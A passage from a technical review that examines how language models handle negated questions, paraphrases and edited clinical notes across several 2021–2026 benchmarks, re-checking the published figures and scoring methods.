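GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer slightly more than half the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40% of the time. Larger Gemma models did better than smaller ones, and the largest, an open model from early 2025, did better than both commercial models. The averages for Llama and OLMo cover only the four text sets, because these models can't take images. Results also varied a lot between sets. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on 73.7% of the questions from one image set but on 34.9% of those from SynthWorlds, the smallest set.

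When the models did change their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind (87–98%), such as another city.

The scoring seems sound. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether two answers were the same, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 98% of the cases they checked. Random variation between runs can't explain the failures, because a model fails this test by giving the same answer twice, and random variation would make that less likely.

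### How odd the questions are

The questions themselves are a bigger problem. Yoon and colleagues started with 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions and had GPT-5.6 Luna check the grammar, the clarity and whether the negation covered the whole question, which left 105,048 pairs. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which adds a reference to time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" seems to rule out former capitals too. But Yoon and colleagues told the model to ignore whether a question sounded natural, so "What is by no means the capital of India?" counts as a good question.

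Hardly anyone would ask that, and a person who heard it might assume a slip of the tongue and reply "New Delhi". Without a human score for comparison, nobody knows how many of the repeated answers a person would also have given.

The wording of a negation can affect how well models answer. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short puzzles about "probably", "might" and "must". One puzzle states that Savir must be at the party and asks whether it is correct that he will probably be there. The negated version begins either "Is it incorrect that…" or "Is it not correct that…", and the expected answer to both is no. Across this pair and a similar one using "invalid" and "not valid", the models averaged 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with the separate "not".

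The strongest models had some of the largest gaps:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid": accuracy (%) | "Not correct" or "not valid": accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6 | 26.3 |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored far below that on questions with "not", so it must have been reading them in another way. In everyday English, "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" usually means "Surely he'll be there?", and the natural reply is yes. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Many of the answers marked wrong are probably correct in everyday English. The amoxicillin question with "not effective" has the same weakness.

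Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because "Is it false that…" has only one reading and average accuracy on it was still 58.4%, compared with 71.0% for "Is it true that…". Changing "party" to a similar word such as "gathering" or "celebration" mattered much less. For the average model, accuracy differed by 3.4 points between the best and worst of five such words.

Many models also favoured one answer regardless of the question. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes almost every time and scored 54.8% overall, but only 9.5% on questions whose correct answer was no. Hasan and colleagues therefore calculate accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is yes and those whose correct answer is no, and report the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. The measure would also suit medical yes-or-no sets such as PubMedQA.

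We can learn little from either experiment about models that reason in writing before they answer. Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could. Yoon and colleagues don't state whether it was on for Qwen3.5, GPT-5.6 Luna or Claude Sonnet 5. Reasoning could matter a lot, because a model that first writes "The capital is Madrid, so any other city will do" is unlikely to answer "Madrid". The figures of 48.0% and 60.3% may therefore understate how well the two commercial models handle negation at their best settings.

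### Suppressing Madrid and promoting Paris

Yoon and colleagues also looked inside four of the smaller open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to find out why they still give the original answer when a question is negated. A language model processes a question in a series of layers, and components called attention heads carry information from one word's position to another's. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the effect of "not" passes mainly through the other words, such as "the capital of", to the end of the question, where the model produces its answer.

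At that point the effect is much the same for every question. It is a general signal of negation that doesn't yet contain a particular new answer. Subtracting the signal restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases in Gemma 3 12B, but had a weaker effect in the Llama and Qwen models.

The signal then changes the rest of the computation. Attention heads that would normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" do so less, while others strengthen the information that the answer should be a city. A set of neurons also raises the scores of particular cities, such as Paris, and tends to favour the same few whatever the original answer was. That works for Spain, but for "What is not the capital of France?" it would promote Paris, the answer the question excludes.

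The models' answers fit this account. For each kind of question, Yoon and colleagues identified the answer a model gave most often under negation. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and question set, the model was more likely to repeat the original answer when it was also this most common answer.

Models also repeated their original answer more often when they had given it a higher probability. This is probably because the correction only lowers Madrid's score, which can still leave it ahead of the other answers. In Gemma 3 12B, the attention that one head gave to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model went on to change its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated itself.

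When Yoon and colleagues strengthened the correction by doubling the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons, Gemma 3 12B gave a different answer in about 41% of the cases where it had previously repeated its original answer. Confidence predicts repetition, but they haven't shown why. They checked whether the heads that retrieve the original answer supported it more strongly in the failed cases, and found no sign of this in any of the four models.

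Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation for errors with negation in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They had six small open models complete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a…". The models rated the right word as more likely than a wrong one in only 45–58% of cases, against 92–97% when the sentences had no "not". Yet adding "not" moved the odds towards the right word in at least 95% of cases.

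According to Zhou and colleagues, the models process the "not" correctly in their middle layers, but attention heads in later layers then promote words that often occur with "amphibian", such as "frog". Blocking these heads raised accuracy to 64–69%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because they chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they tested it on.

One account is that the correction is too weak, the other that something later overrides it, and both could be partly right. In both accounts, "not" has a clear effect inside the model, which is some evidence against the idea that models simply treat it as a typing error. Researchers can only do this kind of work on models whose internals are open, so GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 may fail for other reasons.

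### Training a stronger correction

Yoon and colleagues used their findings to design a training method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). Before a model prints a word, it gives every possible word a score, called a logit. Let $z(x)$ be the scores for the original question and $z(x^{\text{neg}})$ those for the negated one. ALiT multiplies the change that "not" already causes by a factor $\beta$ of at least 1:

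$$\tilde{z}(\beta) = z(x) + \beta\,[\,z(x^{\text{neg}}) - z(x)\,]$$

ALiT increases $\beta$ until another answer leads the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead the runner-up. It then trains the model to produce those scores. Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, and adding "not" changes the scores to 8 and 7. Madrid still scores higher. Its original lead was 4, so ALiT enlarges the change until Paris leads by 4. This takes a $\beta$ of about 2.7 and gives Paris 8.7 and Madrid 4.7. A more confident original answer has a bigger lead, so it gets a bigger correction. The training also penalises any change in the model's answers to ordinary questions.

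Training Gemma 3 12B on PopQA, one of the six question sets, raised the share of changed answers on new PopQA questions from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table shows the results on the other five sets, with three standard training methods for comparison.

| Training | Answer changed (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) | Diversity of answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 |
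| Fine-tuning on sample alternatives | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 |
| Penalising the original answer | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| Preferring an alternative to the original answer | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 |

Diversity is the share of answers other than the most common one. Fine-tuning on sample alternatives does about as well as ALiT in the first column, but the model does this by repeating a few stock answers. When the stock answer was the one to avoid, the share of changed answers fell from 34.2% before training to 18.8% after. Luz de Araujo and Roth saw similar shortcuts in models they trained on CheckList. The last two methods often produced answers of the wrong kind.

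ALiT raised the figure from 34.2% to 40.2%, so the model still repeated its answer in most of these cases. For all other questions the figure was 67.1%. Both are well below ALiT's overall results, so Yoon and colleagues must have averaged them differently.

The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same, and its average on four general benchmarks fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. Earlier attempts to train on behavioural tests had worse results. However, the five other sets use the same four forms of "not" as the training questions. Nobody has shown that ALiT helps with more natural negations, such as the one in the exam question "Which of these four drugs is not safe in pregnancy?"

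### Paraphrases change answers more than scores

The most detailed recent evidence on paraphrases comes from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The models wrote their own answers instead of choosing an option.

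Accuracy averaged over all the paraphrases was usually within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. Results on individual questions changed far more. The result on the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases for up to 23.3% of the questions, and up to 47.6% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. Both maximums come from Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model tested.

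GPT-4.1 was much steadier:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording (%) | Average accuracy, paraphrases (%) | Original differs from the majority (%) | All-variants accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 25.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 84.6 |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 4.3% of the original questions correctly but got them wrong in the majority result, and the reverse was true for 4.4%. For about another 5%, the model switched between a wrong answer and declining to answer. Since about as many questions improved as got worse, GPT-4.1's score doesn't seem to come from memorising the original wording.

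The fourth column is similar to a flip rate but usually lower. It compares the original with a majority, so one odd answer among eight paraphrases doesn't count. It also treats two different wrong answers as the same result.

The 47.6% figure for conflicting results is probably too low. Faghih and colleagues' detailed results show conflicts for 64.1% of the GSM8K problems that Qwen3 0.6B first got right and 66.3% of those it first got wrong, so the overall rate must be about 65%. GPT-4.1's results have the same discrepancy. The summary figure is 15.1%, but the model's all-variants accuracy on GSM8K is 24 points below its original accuracy, so at least 24% of the problems had conflicting results.

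### How good the paraphrases were

Faghih and colleagues took more care over their paraphrases than most testers do. They used GPT-4.1-mini to write each one from a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or "use a casual tone", then removed any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. For the rest, they used GPT-4.1-mini to check that both versions were asking for the same thing, and a separate program to test whether each version implied the other. Five people then judged about 1,250 pairs. Their agreement with the automatic checks ranged from 92.4% on GSM8K to 98.0% on TruthfulQA.

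Even with 92.4% agreement, bad paraphrases could distort all-variants accuracy, because each GSM8K problem had more than eight paraphrases on average and a single bad one can make a problem count as wrong. If every disagreement was a bad paraphrase, and the bad ones were spread at random, about half of the problems would have at least one.

The results suggest that some paraphrases changed the problem, for example by leaving out a number. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B solved every MATH-500 problem in its original wording and 93.6% of them in every version. On the much easier GSM8K, it solved 95.4% in the original wording but only 71.1% in every version. Average accuracy on GSM8K also fell by between 3.3 and 6.4 points for all 13 models. A missing number would affect strong and weak models alike, whereas confusing wording would probably affect mainly the weak ones.

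A stricter check supports the same conclusion. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, agreement with the human judges rose to about 97.7%. The share of problems on which the original result differed from the majority fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5. Faghih and colleagues conclude that the stricter check does not change their findings. That is fair for the weaker models, but measured instability fell by a third to a half for the two GPT-4.1 models. Part of this fall may have occurred because the stricter check also left fewer paraphrases per problem.

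Faghih and colleagues turned randomness off but did not repeat identical runs to measure how much the results still varied. Ordinary variation between runs could account for part of a 2% or 3% rate, but it is unlikely to explain most of GPT-4.1's 13.9% rate on SimpleQA.

Larger models and models with reasoning switched on were generally more consistent. Qwen3 32B's all-variants accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 44.1% to 69.8% with reasoning. Reasoning can correct a slip in a calculation, but it made four of the six Qwen3 models less consistent on SimpleQA, where it can't supply obscure facts that the models never learned. Qwen3 32B's original result differed from the majority on 20.5% of the SimpleQA questions with reasoning, up from 15.0% without it.

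The newest of the 13 models, GPT-4.1 and the Qwen3 family, date from April 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Larger and more accurate models tended to be steadier, so current models are probably steadier than GPT-4.1, but this experiment can't show by how much.

### Having the model reword the question

Models often answered at least one version of a question correctly after getting the original wrong. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't always retrieve it. That inference is reasonable for SimpleQA, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It wouldn't work for a medical exam question with four options, because a model guessing at random on eight versions would be right at least once 90% of the time.

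They then tried a simple remedy called self-paraphrasing. They used a single prompt to have the model write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user means, and give one final answer. They tested it with seven models on part of SimpleQA, where a model may also decline to answer. Six of the seven gave more correct answers, with gains of 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points. The table shows four of the models.

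| Model | Correct, before → after (%) | Wrong, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 |

GPT-3.5 had the largest gain in correct answers, but its wrong answers rose by 28.7 points. Both increases came mostly from answering questions it had previously declined, and the share of its attempted answers that were correct fell from 19% to 15%. Someone with a medical question would be better off with the original prompt, because "I don't know" does less harm than a confident mistake. GPT-4.1's result is more promising, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o declined more often, which reduced its wrong answers by more than its correct ones.

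## CheckList-style tests on patient notes and clinical trial reports

By 2021, researchers were using CheckList's design in medicine to test models that predicted hospital patients' outcomes. Later tests were closer to question answering. In a 2024 competition, for instance, models judged whether a clinical trial report supported a statement, which is much like answering a yes-or-no question about the report.

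### Changing the patient's age, gender or ethnicity

*What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) is an early example. It tested three models that use a patient's hospital admission notes to estimate the probability that the patient will die in hospital and the probability of each diagnosis at discharge. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital.

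A program edited one characteristic at a time in all 9,829 test notes. It set the age to every value from 18 to 89, and to "over 90". It made every patient female, then male, then transgender, and changed the pronouns. It gave every patient each of four ethnicities in turn, or removed any mention of ethnicity. Every version describes the same patients, so any difference in the average prediction comes from the edited words.

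These edits don't fit CheckList's invariance or directional expectation tests very well. Age affects the risk of dying, so the prediction should change, but nobody knows by exactly how much. Van Aken and colleagues therefore set no pass mark and reported how much the predictions changed. The table shows the average predicted risk of death, in per cent, for some of the versions.

| Version of the notes | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
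|---|---|---|---|
| All female | 33.5 | 23.9 | 11.9 |
| All male | 33.3 | 24.5 | 12.1 |
| All transgender | 32.6 | 22.9 | 11.7 |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 33.3 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| All White | 32.9 | 23.5 | 11.9 |
| All African American | 32.9 | 23.9 | 11.6 |

The shifts are small, at most 1.6 percentage points. All three models gave transgender patients the lowest risk. The training data contained only seven such patients, and van Aken and colleagues think the models learned a lower risk because most of these patients were young. If so, the models would underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

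Age had a more varied effect. BioBERT's estimate of the risk of death hardly changed with age until the patient was over 90. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and steeply after 90, while CORe's followed the training data closely, including its random fluctuations. The models also predicted irregular heartbeats more often at 73 than at 74, which suggests that they treated the two ages as unrelated words.

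The three models scored almost the same on AUROC, the usual measure of accuracy. For this task, AUROC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. PubMedBERT scored 0.843, CORe 0.840 and BioBERT 0.826.

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't reflect that PubMedBERT's average predicted risk is nearly three times BioBERT's. A group with only a handful of patients hardly affects the score. Two models can also reach similar rankings from different clues, since a long note contains many signs of how ill someone is besides their age.

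All three models use the BERT architecture and were fine-tuned in the same way, but they were pretrained on different texts. PubMedBERT was pretrained only on biomedical articles, BioBERT on general text and then biomedical articles, and CORe on both plus clinical notes and case reports. Van Aken and colleagues attribute the differences in behaviour to pretraining. That is plausible, but they seem to have tested only one trained copy of each model, so chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

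They also warn that the most accurate model, PubMedBERT, was especially sensitive to gender and ethnicity. This is true of its diagnoses, but CORe's mortality predictions changed more than PubMedBERT's. An average can also hide large changes for individual patients, just as accuracy can hide flipped answers. The exact figures are now mainly of historical interest, because these models only produce probabilities for a fixed list of outcomes and can't answer a question in words.

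### Judging statements about clinical trials

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2024 Task 2* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) gave each model one section of a clinical trial report and a statement about it. The model had to answer "entailment" if the report supported the statement and "contradiction" if it did not. Some statements compared two trials.

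The original statements came from *NLI4CT* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), which contains 2,400 expert-labelled statements about breast cancer trials. According to *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), 223 of the test statements require the model to recognise different words for the same thing, 148 to compare quantities and 95 to calculate a quantity, with some overlap between these groups.

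For the competition, Jullien and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the 500 test statements, and people corrected the results. They also put unrelated medical definitions in front of the statements. Here is one statement with its edits:

| Edit | Statement | Correct answer | Number in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "The primary trial intervention protocol lasts a total of 14 days." | Entailment | 500 |
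| Paraphrase | "The primary clinical trial's intervention treatment plan has a duration of 14 days." | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Numerical paraphrase | "… lasts 2 weeks" | Entailment | 224 |
| Added definition | A definition of "lacks energy", then the original | Entailment | 1,500 |
| Contradiction | "… spans an entire year" | Contradiction | 1,500 |
| Numerical contradiction | "… lasts a total of 3 hours" | Contradiction | 276 |

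Jullien and colleagues define two scores. Let $f(y_i)$ be the model's answer to an original statement and $f(x_i)$ its answer to the edited one, with 1 for "entailment" and 0 for "contradiction". Consistency covers the $N$ edited statements whose correct answer is the same as before:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1 - |f(y_i) - f(x_i)|\bigr)$$

Faithfulness covers those whose correct answer is different, and only where the model got the original right:

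$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|f(y_i) - f(x_i)|$$

Suppose a model predicts "entailment" for the original statement about 14 days, for the paraphrase and for the version with the definition, but "contradiction" for "2 weeks". Its consistency on this item is two out of three. Consistency, as defined here, is one minus the flip rate. If the model rejects "an entire year" but accepts "3 hours", its faithfulness is one out of two.

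### The competition's scores

Twenty-five teams described their systems. Gema, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Edinburgh Clinical NLP at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, used GPT-4 without extra training and came joint first on the average of the three scores. Micluța-Câmpeanu, Creangă and colleagues (2024), in *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2*, used SOLAR, a much smaller open model, and broke its errors down by type of edit. The table shows both teams' systems, three other leading ones and one weak one. For comparison, its last two rows show calculated scores for a program that always gives the same answer.

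| System | F1 on original statements | Faithfulness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (team FZI-WIM) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Mistral 7B (Lisbon) | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (NYCU-NLP) | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 (Gema and colleagues) | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| BART (Concordia University) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
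| Always "entailment" | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Always "contradiction" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

F1 here combines the share of accepted statements that are true with the share of true statements that are accepted. Half of the original statements are true, so a program that accepts everything scores 0.67. Jullien and colleagues describe their F1 as an average over both answers, which would give such a program 0.33, but the published figures match F1 calculated for "entailment" alone.

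The consistency and faithfulness scores don't match their formulas either. The BART system's faithfulness is almost zero, so it must have given nearly the same answer to everything. Its consistency should then be close to 1, but the published figure is 0.39. The faithfulness formula counts only statements whose original the model got right, so the total should differ between models, but every faithfulness score that Gema and colleagues report corresponds to a whole number of statements out of 864.

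All of these figures fit a simpler rule, in which both scores are the share of edited statements that a model labels correctly. The last two rows of the table use this rule. The BART system scores almost the same as a program that always answers "entailment". Gema and colleagues retrained a medical model, Meditron-7B, which reached a faithfulness of 0.956, higher than GPT-4's. However, its F1 was only 0.198 and its consistency 0.617, so it evidently answered "contradiction" nearly every time.

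High faithfulness alone therefore means little. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues also point out that a model can raise the score by answering "contradiction" more often whenever the wording changes. Their system had a faithfulness of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.63 without worked examples in the prompt. With two examples, faithfulness fell to 0.83 and F1 rose to 0.71. GPT-4's result is more convincing because all three of its scores are high.

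The consistency scores are also easy to misread. GPT-4's score of 0.78 means that 22% of its answers were wrong, not that it changed its answer after 22% of the edits. It may have got many of the same statements wrong in their original wording too. Moreover, about 900 of the 4,136 statements in this group are contradictions of statements that were already false, so their meaning changes even though the correct answer stays the same.

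Jullien and colleagues found that faithfulness was higher than consistency on average (0.72 against 0.67). The two groups of statements have different mixes of correct answers, so this doesn't show that paraphrases are harder for models than changes of meaning. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues conclude that their model is too sensitive to wording, but its F1 was only slightly lower on the paraphrases (0.69) than on the original statements (0.71). They also cite perfect recall on the contradictions. This is weak support because every statement in that group has the same correct answer, which guarantees that either precision or recall will be perfect.

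Their hand-made tests of numbers are more informative. One report described a 21-day treatment cycle, and the model accepted a statement that the cycle was 30 days long. It also accepted 28 and 31 days but rejected the other wrong values they tried between 26 and 34. The model seems to have accepted any number that could be the length of a month. This happened only when the prompt contained two worked examples. The model also changed some answers when an abbreviation such as "HER2" appeared in lower case.

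### Edits that keep the answer but not the meaning

Some of the competition's paraphrases may change the meaning of the original statement. One model answer in the instructions to ChatGPT turns a statement that a trial "does not specify an age range" into a statement that patients aged 30 to 60 can be eligible. The second statement roughly follows from the first but gives much less information. Another model answer replaces an organ transplant in the last month with a liver transplant in the last week. ChatGPT probably produced more edits of this kind. People reviewed its edits, but Jullien and colleagues give no error rate.

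Several of the contradictions, however, are very easy. One pairs a 14-day trial with a claim that it lasts 3 hours, and one of the model answers mentions an impossible 105% reduction in a percentage of cells. The published examples mostly change a value or swap "eligible" for "excluded", so a high score on them shows little about how a model handles an added "not".

The added definitions have a different weakness, which is that a team can remove them before running the model. Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues removed most of them by keeping only the first sentence that contained the word "trial". That is a sensible way to clean up the input, but the model's score on these statements then doesn't measure whether extra text would change its answers. Other teams trained their models on their own edits, which resembled the competition's. Jullien and colleagues warn that such systems may do worse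 on new kinds of edit, as happened with models that other researchers trained on CheckList.

Models that judge entailment can also help check edits. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses them to verify that two versions of a clinical prompt have the same meaning before comparing a model's answers. Checking entailment in both directions should catch the age-range example, because the original statement doesn't follow from the edited one.

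The competition is similar to medical question answering because its statements can be rephrased as questions, such as "Does the treatment last 14 days?" It is closest to PubMedQA, where the model is also given the text that contains the answer. Licensing exam questions usually require the model to remember medical facts, which the competition hardly tests.

### Changing one vital sign at a time

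In *DeVisE*, Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues (2025) also tested predictions about intensive-care patients, but with large language models. They took 1,001 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and removed everything that doctors learned after admission. Eight models, none trained on the task, predicted whether the patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of stay would fall into.

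Each edit changes a single variable: age, gender, ethnicity or one of six vital signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure or temperature. In one note about a patient with advanced lung cancer, for example, the heart rate goes from 94 to 120 beats per minute. Tagliabue and colleagues made 166,731 such edits. They used a scale based on clinical guidelines to decide whether each new vital sign was better or worse than the old one. If it was worse, the predicted risk of death and length of stay should rise, as in a directional expectation test.

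Each note also has a template version that lists only the age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs. The table gives averages over the eight models for the edits to vital signs.

| Prediction and type of note | Accuracy (%) | Answer changed after edit (%) | Prediction moved in the expected direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, full note | 62 | 4.4 | 67.1 |
| Death, template | 84 | 21.9 | 87.9 |
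| Length of stay, full note | 29 | 3.4 | 65.2 |
| Length of stay, template | 26 | 29.0 | 81.0 |

A changed answer in the third column may be right, because these edits change the patient's condition, so the column isn't a flip rate in the usual sense. The models changed their answers five to nine times as often on templates as on full notes. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the rest of a full note dilutes the effect of a vital sign. This dilution may be reasonable, since one heart rate adds little to what a doctor already knows about a patient with advanced cancer. But a test on short templates can therefore greatly overstate how strongly a model reacts to the same detail in a real note.

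On full notes, the predictions moved in the expected direction only about two thirds of the time, compared with about half by chance. Some of the expectations are debatable. The scale counts a systolic blood pressure of 90 to 119 as normal, but these patients averaged 129. Lowering it from 129 to 95 therefore counts as an improvement, while a doctor in intensive care might worry about shock. Tagliabue and colleagues also drew new values evenly from each range, and the lowest range for heart rate is 1 to 40 beats per minute. They acknowledge that this produces some very rare values.

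Models that rarely changed their answers weren't necessarily reliable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed 1.6% of its mortality predictions on the templates and was right 93% of the time. But 93% of the patients survived, and its other scores show that it predicted survival for almost everyone. Phi4-14B, a smaller model, changed 0.9% of its predictions on full notes, but its accuracy was 28%, so it must have predicted death for most of the patients.

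The length-of-stay results need similar caution. The four ranges are about equally common, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and the models were right 26–29% of the time. They could barely predict length of stay, whichever way an edit moved their estimates.

Among the demographic edits, changing age had the largest effect. Changing gender or ethnicity had a smaller effect on average but still changed up to 23% of answers for some models and groups. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for White, Asian and female patients.

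Predicting a patient's future differs from answering an exam question because the note doesn't settle the answer, and two doctors could reasonably disagree. DeVisE can show that a model's prediction shifts in a sensible direction when a number in the note changes, but not that the prediction is correct. *MediEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Qu and Färber, comes closer to question answering by placing true and false medical statements in the context of real patient records.

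### Twelve ways to give the same instruction

The wording of the instruction can also vary while the patient's note stays the same. In *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024) had twelve medical professionals from several countries each write instructions for 16 tasks. In ten tasks, the model classified a patient, for example by whether the notes indicated alcohol abuse. In the other six, it extracted information, such as drug names. The professionals wrote naturally and weren't trying to confuse the models.

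Seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters then followed each instruction. The gap between the best and worst instruction for the same task and model reached 0.6 in AUROC, which can be the difference between a nearly perfect classifier and one that does worse than guessing. For extraction, the gap in F1 reached 0.4.

These are the largest gaps, and the strongest classifier, Mistral 7B, was much steadier. It averaged 0.98 on alcohol abuse, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the twelve instructions, while Clinical Camel, a medical model, averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.18. Mistral's standard deviation was below 0.06 on nine of the ten classification tasks. It was 0.18 on the tenth, which asked whether patients could make their own decisions. That task and four others had only 86 patients each, so a few changed answers could move the score noticeably.

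Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues describe the medical models as especially brittle, but their detailed results are mixed. Clinical Camel varied more than the general model it was based on for most of the extraction tasks. Asclepius, another medical model, varied less than its general counterpart on 12 of the 16 tasks.

The choice of instruction also affected the performance gap between White and non-White patients. When Asclepius predicted deaths, its AUROC was up to 0.35 lower for non-White patients. This result is fragile, because the test included only 49 non-White patients and AUROC depends heavily on how the model ranks the few who died.

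The twelve instructions had the same purpose, but nobody checked that they had exactly the same meaning. One doctor might ask about "alcohol abuse" and another about drinking above a recommended limit, which would change the right answer for some patients. The experiment realistically measures how much results depend on who writes the instruction, but it can't separate the effect of wording from differences in what the writers asked for. The writers also couldn't see the models' answers and improve their instructions, as a doctor using a chatbot could.

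The scoring also differed from ordinary use. For classification, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the permitted labels as the first word of the answer, even if the model would have written something else. They also split long notes into pieces and counted a patient as positive if any piece was positive, so an instruction that slightly biased the model towards positive answers could produce many false alarms. They note that larger commercial models may be less sensitive to how instructions are worded. Patients' own questions, which come without a fixed task or a list of permitted answers, probably vary even more than these instructions.

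## Paraphrases and synonyms in biomedical questions

Two experiments from 2024 tested the meaning-preserving edits in the amoxicillin example, paraphrases and brand names, on hundreds of medical questions. Paraphrasing PubMedQA questions barely changed the models' average scores, but replacing generic drug names with brand names in exam questions lowered most models' scores by several points. But the tests also differed in that only the PubMedQA questions come with a text containing the evidence.

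### Paraphrasing PubMedQA

In *RAMBLA*, Bolton, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2024) tested four models as assistants for people who read biomedical papers. They used the roughly 890 PubMedQA questions that experts had answered with yes or no. Each model got the question and the abstract without its conclusion, and had to answer yes or no. Bolton and colleagues then had GPT-4 reword every question once, instructing it to keep the meaning identical. The abstracts stayed the same, and all four models got the same rewordings.

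The table gives F1 scores. The last two columns give scores after edits to the abstract instead of the question. In one, GPT-4 rewrote the abstract to support the opposite answer. In the other, Bolton and colleagues added two unrelated passages.

| Model | Original | Question paraphrased | Abstract reversed | Unrelated text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.836 | 0.819 | 0.924 | 0.789 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.848 | 0.836 | 0.910 | 0.775 |
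| Llama 2 7B | 0.753 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.599 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.781 | 0.780 | 0.894 | 0.484 |

F1 here seems to be the average of separate scores for yes and no answers. In a related test where half the correct answers were yes and half were no, Llama 2 answered yes almost every time and scored about 0.34, which is what such an average would give. A model therefore can't score high in this table by always answering yes.

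Paraphrasing lowered every score, but never by more than 0.025. Bolton and colleagues conclude that the models kept their performance, and take this to suggest that the models had not simply memorised the questions and answers. Their conclusion about performance is fair for the average score, but their inference about memorisation is weaker, because a model that had memorised PubMedQA might still recognise an item from its unchanged abstract.

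### How many answers may have changed

Bolton and colleagues don't report flip rates, and a stable F1 score doesn't rule out many changed answers. Mistral's score fell by 0.001, or about one question in 890. That could mean one right answer became wrong, or that 101 became wrong while 100 wrong ones became right. If F1 roughly equals accuracy here, the upper limit that Ok and colleagues derived allows flip rates of up to 44% for Mistral and 35% for GPT-4. The real rates are probably much lower, but when Faghih and colleagues paraphrased general questions, many of GPT-4.1's individual results changed even though its average barely moved.

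The number of flips also matters for deciding whether a small drop is real. GPT-4's drop of 0.017 corresponds to about 15 questions. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if 20 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, but it could easily explain the drop if the numbers were 100 and 85. Bolton and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for each score, and GPT-4's intervals before and after paraphrasing overlap (0.81–0.86 and 0.79–0.84). This overlap doesn't establish whether the drop is real, because separate intervals ignore that both scores come from the same questions.

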